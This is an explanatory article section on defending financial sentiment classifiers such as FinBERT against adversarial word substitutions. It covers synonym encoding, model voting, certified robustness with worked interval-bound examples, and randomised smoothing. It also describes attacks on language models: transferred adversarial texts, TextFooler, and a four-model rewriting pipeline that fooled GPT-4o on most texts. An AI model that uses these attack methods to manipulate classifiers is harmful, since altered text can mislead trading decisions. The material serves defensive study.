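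Synonym encoding replaces every word in a group of synonyms with a single representative. If "rose", "climbed" and "increased" all become "rose", swapping one for another can't affect the label. The defence depends on how well the groups are chosen. If a group contained both "rose" and "fell", the classifier couldn't distinguish between them.

A language model can also paraphrase each text before it reaches the classifier, which is meant to disrupt the attacker's chosen wording. Sultana and colleagues found that this stopped between 0% and 40% of their attacks, depending on the task. Paraphrasing requires an extra language model call for every text, and with FinBERT the paraphrase itself might change the label.

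### Combining different models

A firm can also use a majority vote across several models. If an altered text has an independent 30% chance of fooling each of three models, it fools at least two of them 21.6% of the time. If the models share the same weaknesses, the rate stays at 30%, and the firm pays to run two extra models with no benefit.

Different models seem to share weaknesses, which is discouraging for a defence that has them vote. An attack by Enhos and colleagues used a dictionary compiled on BERT and succeeded on 98.5% of texts against a convolutional network and 99.1% against a recurrent one, although it could also query both networks and learn from earlier attempts. Sultana and colleagues took texts that had succeeded against one model and tried them on others without further search, and these worked 68% to 100% of the time. Some of those texts had become less offensive or less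 like spam, so the second model's new label may have been correct. Neither study directly attacked a vote among models. Disagreement between FinBERT and a very different model may be more useful for deciding when to hold back a trade than for finding the right label.

### Proving that no substitution works

Certified robustness uses a proof instead of a search for attacks. The defender specifies a set of candidate replacements for each word and proves that no combination of them changes the label. The proof covers every attack that stays within these sets, including attacks not yet invented.

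Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let every word in a text change at once. A typical IMDb review then has about 10³¹ versions, too many to test, so their method, interval bound propagation, instead computes a range for every number inside the network.

Suppose a word has two acceptable substitutes, each word's embedding has two numbers, and the model computes a score as 2 × first number − second number. The label is positive if the score is above 0.5.

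| Word | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| rose | (1.0, 0.2) | 1.8 |
| increased | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.0 |
| climbed | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.8 |

The first number lies between 0.6 and 1.0 and the second between 0.2 and 0.6. The score therefore can't be lower than 2 × 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.6. This is above 0.5, so the label is certified.

The bound is conservative because it combines the first number in the embedding of "climbed" with the second number in the embedding of "increased", and no word has that combined embedding. If the threshold were 0.7, all three words would still pass, but the method could not prove it.

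The true worst score for this word is 0.8, so the bound is too low by 0.2. Longer texts make this error larger. In a model that adds up word scores, ten such words would make the bound too low by 2.0.

Depth loosens the bounds more, because the calculation treats each layer's inputs as if they varied independently. Suppose a layer turns two numbers into their sum and their difference. Both inputs in the example have a range of width 0.4, so both outputs get a range of width 0.8, and a second such layer widens the ranges to 1.6. But the two layers together just double the original numbers, so the true width is only 0.8. After 12 such layers, as many as FinBERT has, the computed ranges would be 64 times too wide. Real layers are more complicated, but *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports the same exponential growth and found the bounds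 too loose to use on BERT.

Jia and colleagues partly solved the problem for smaller networks by training them to keep the bounds tight. On IMDb, accuracy under attack was 75%, compared with 8% after ordinary training and 35% after adding altered texts to the training data.

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, show the drawbacks of such training. Their own methods, GBM and S-GBT, limit how fast the output can change as the word embeddings change. These results are for a convolutional network on IMDb. The third column covers only reviews that the model classified correctly before the attack. The last column is the product of the two rates, which estimates the share of all reviews that the model classifies correctly under attack.

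| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Still right under PWWS | Right under attack, all reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7% | 0.6% | 1% |
| Adversarial training (ATFL) | 85.0% | 63.6% | 54% |
| Synonym encoding | 87.6% | 62.2% | 54% |
| Interval bounds | 81.7% | 75.9% | 62% |
| GBM | 90.2% | 76.3% | 69% |
| S-GBT | 79.4% | 80.3% | 64% |

S-GBT has the best figure in the third column, but it loses so much ordinary accuracy that GBM does better overall. Bouri and colleagues also describe 90.7% on another dataset as certified accuracy, but their results table lists it as accuracy under a swarm attack, which tests robustness without proving it.

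Randomised smoothing works on models of any depth. It hides random words, labels many such versions of the text and takes the majority label. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) apply it to large language models, filling the gaps with similar words and discarding versions whose meaning has changed too much. The guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, such as 99%, and each text needs many runs of the model. Smoothing can also reduce accuracy on unaltered text. The 2022 study reports that SAFER, an earlier smoothing method, lowered it from 96% to 82%.

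Smoothing has another drawback for financial text, because Wang and colleagues' guarantee covers every text that differs from the original in at most *d* words, whatever the new words are. A certificate for one changed word in "profit rose" would therefore also cover "profit fell", and prove that the classifier gives both the same label. A certificate for financial text needs candidate sets that exclude words that reverse the meaning.

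These studies used film reviews and other general text, and nobody appears to have published a certificate for a financial sentiment classifier. For headlines, a firm could test every edit instead of computing interval bounds. With 8 candidates per word, a 12-word headline has 4,320 one-word and two-word edits, which FinBERT could label in 43 seconds at a hundredth of a second each. The firm would have only the received text, which might already be altered, but if every substitution is reversible, the original is among the versions tested. If all the versions get the same label, an attack that substituted one or two words cannot have changed the label.

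### Would a newer language model solve the problem?

A general language model would probably resist crude word swaps better than FinBERT. Sultana and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. PromptAttack succeeded at most 1.15% of the time against these models. This older method adds typos, swaps synonyms and paraphrases without analysing why the model chose its label.

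The researchers' own attacks did much better. In the stronger one, a language model explains the target's label, a second plans how to change it, a third rewrites the text, and a fourth checks the meaning. After up to eight rounds, this fooled GPT-4o on 47% to 97% of texts, depending on the task, for about seven cents per text. The attacker needed only the target's labels. The rates are probably too high, because the researchers found that some rewrites softened the offensive content or invented new facts. The attack also rewrites freely, so its results don't show the effect of changing a single word.

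Financial training does not seem to help larger models much. On Financial PhraseBank, TextFooler succeeded slightly more often against FinGPT (8.3–9.6%) than against FinBERT. ChameleonAttack also more than halved the accuracy of every financial agent that Liu and colleagues tested. However, the general models inside those agents were small, and the attack adds text.

GPT-4o is also old, and there appears to be no published test of the strongest 2026 models under word substitution on financial text. These newer models may well treat a falling loss as good news, which would remove some of FinBERT's worst errors. Attackers also can't compute the gradients of a model that runs only on its maker's servers, whereas they can compute FinBERT's. A firm that switched from FinBERT would pay more per headline and wait longer for each label, but it might not lose accuracy, since FinBERT's small lead over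 Claude Opus 4.5 in Bisharat and Hean's comparison came on a dataset that FinBERT was trained on.
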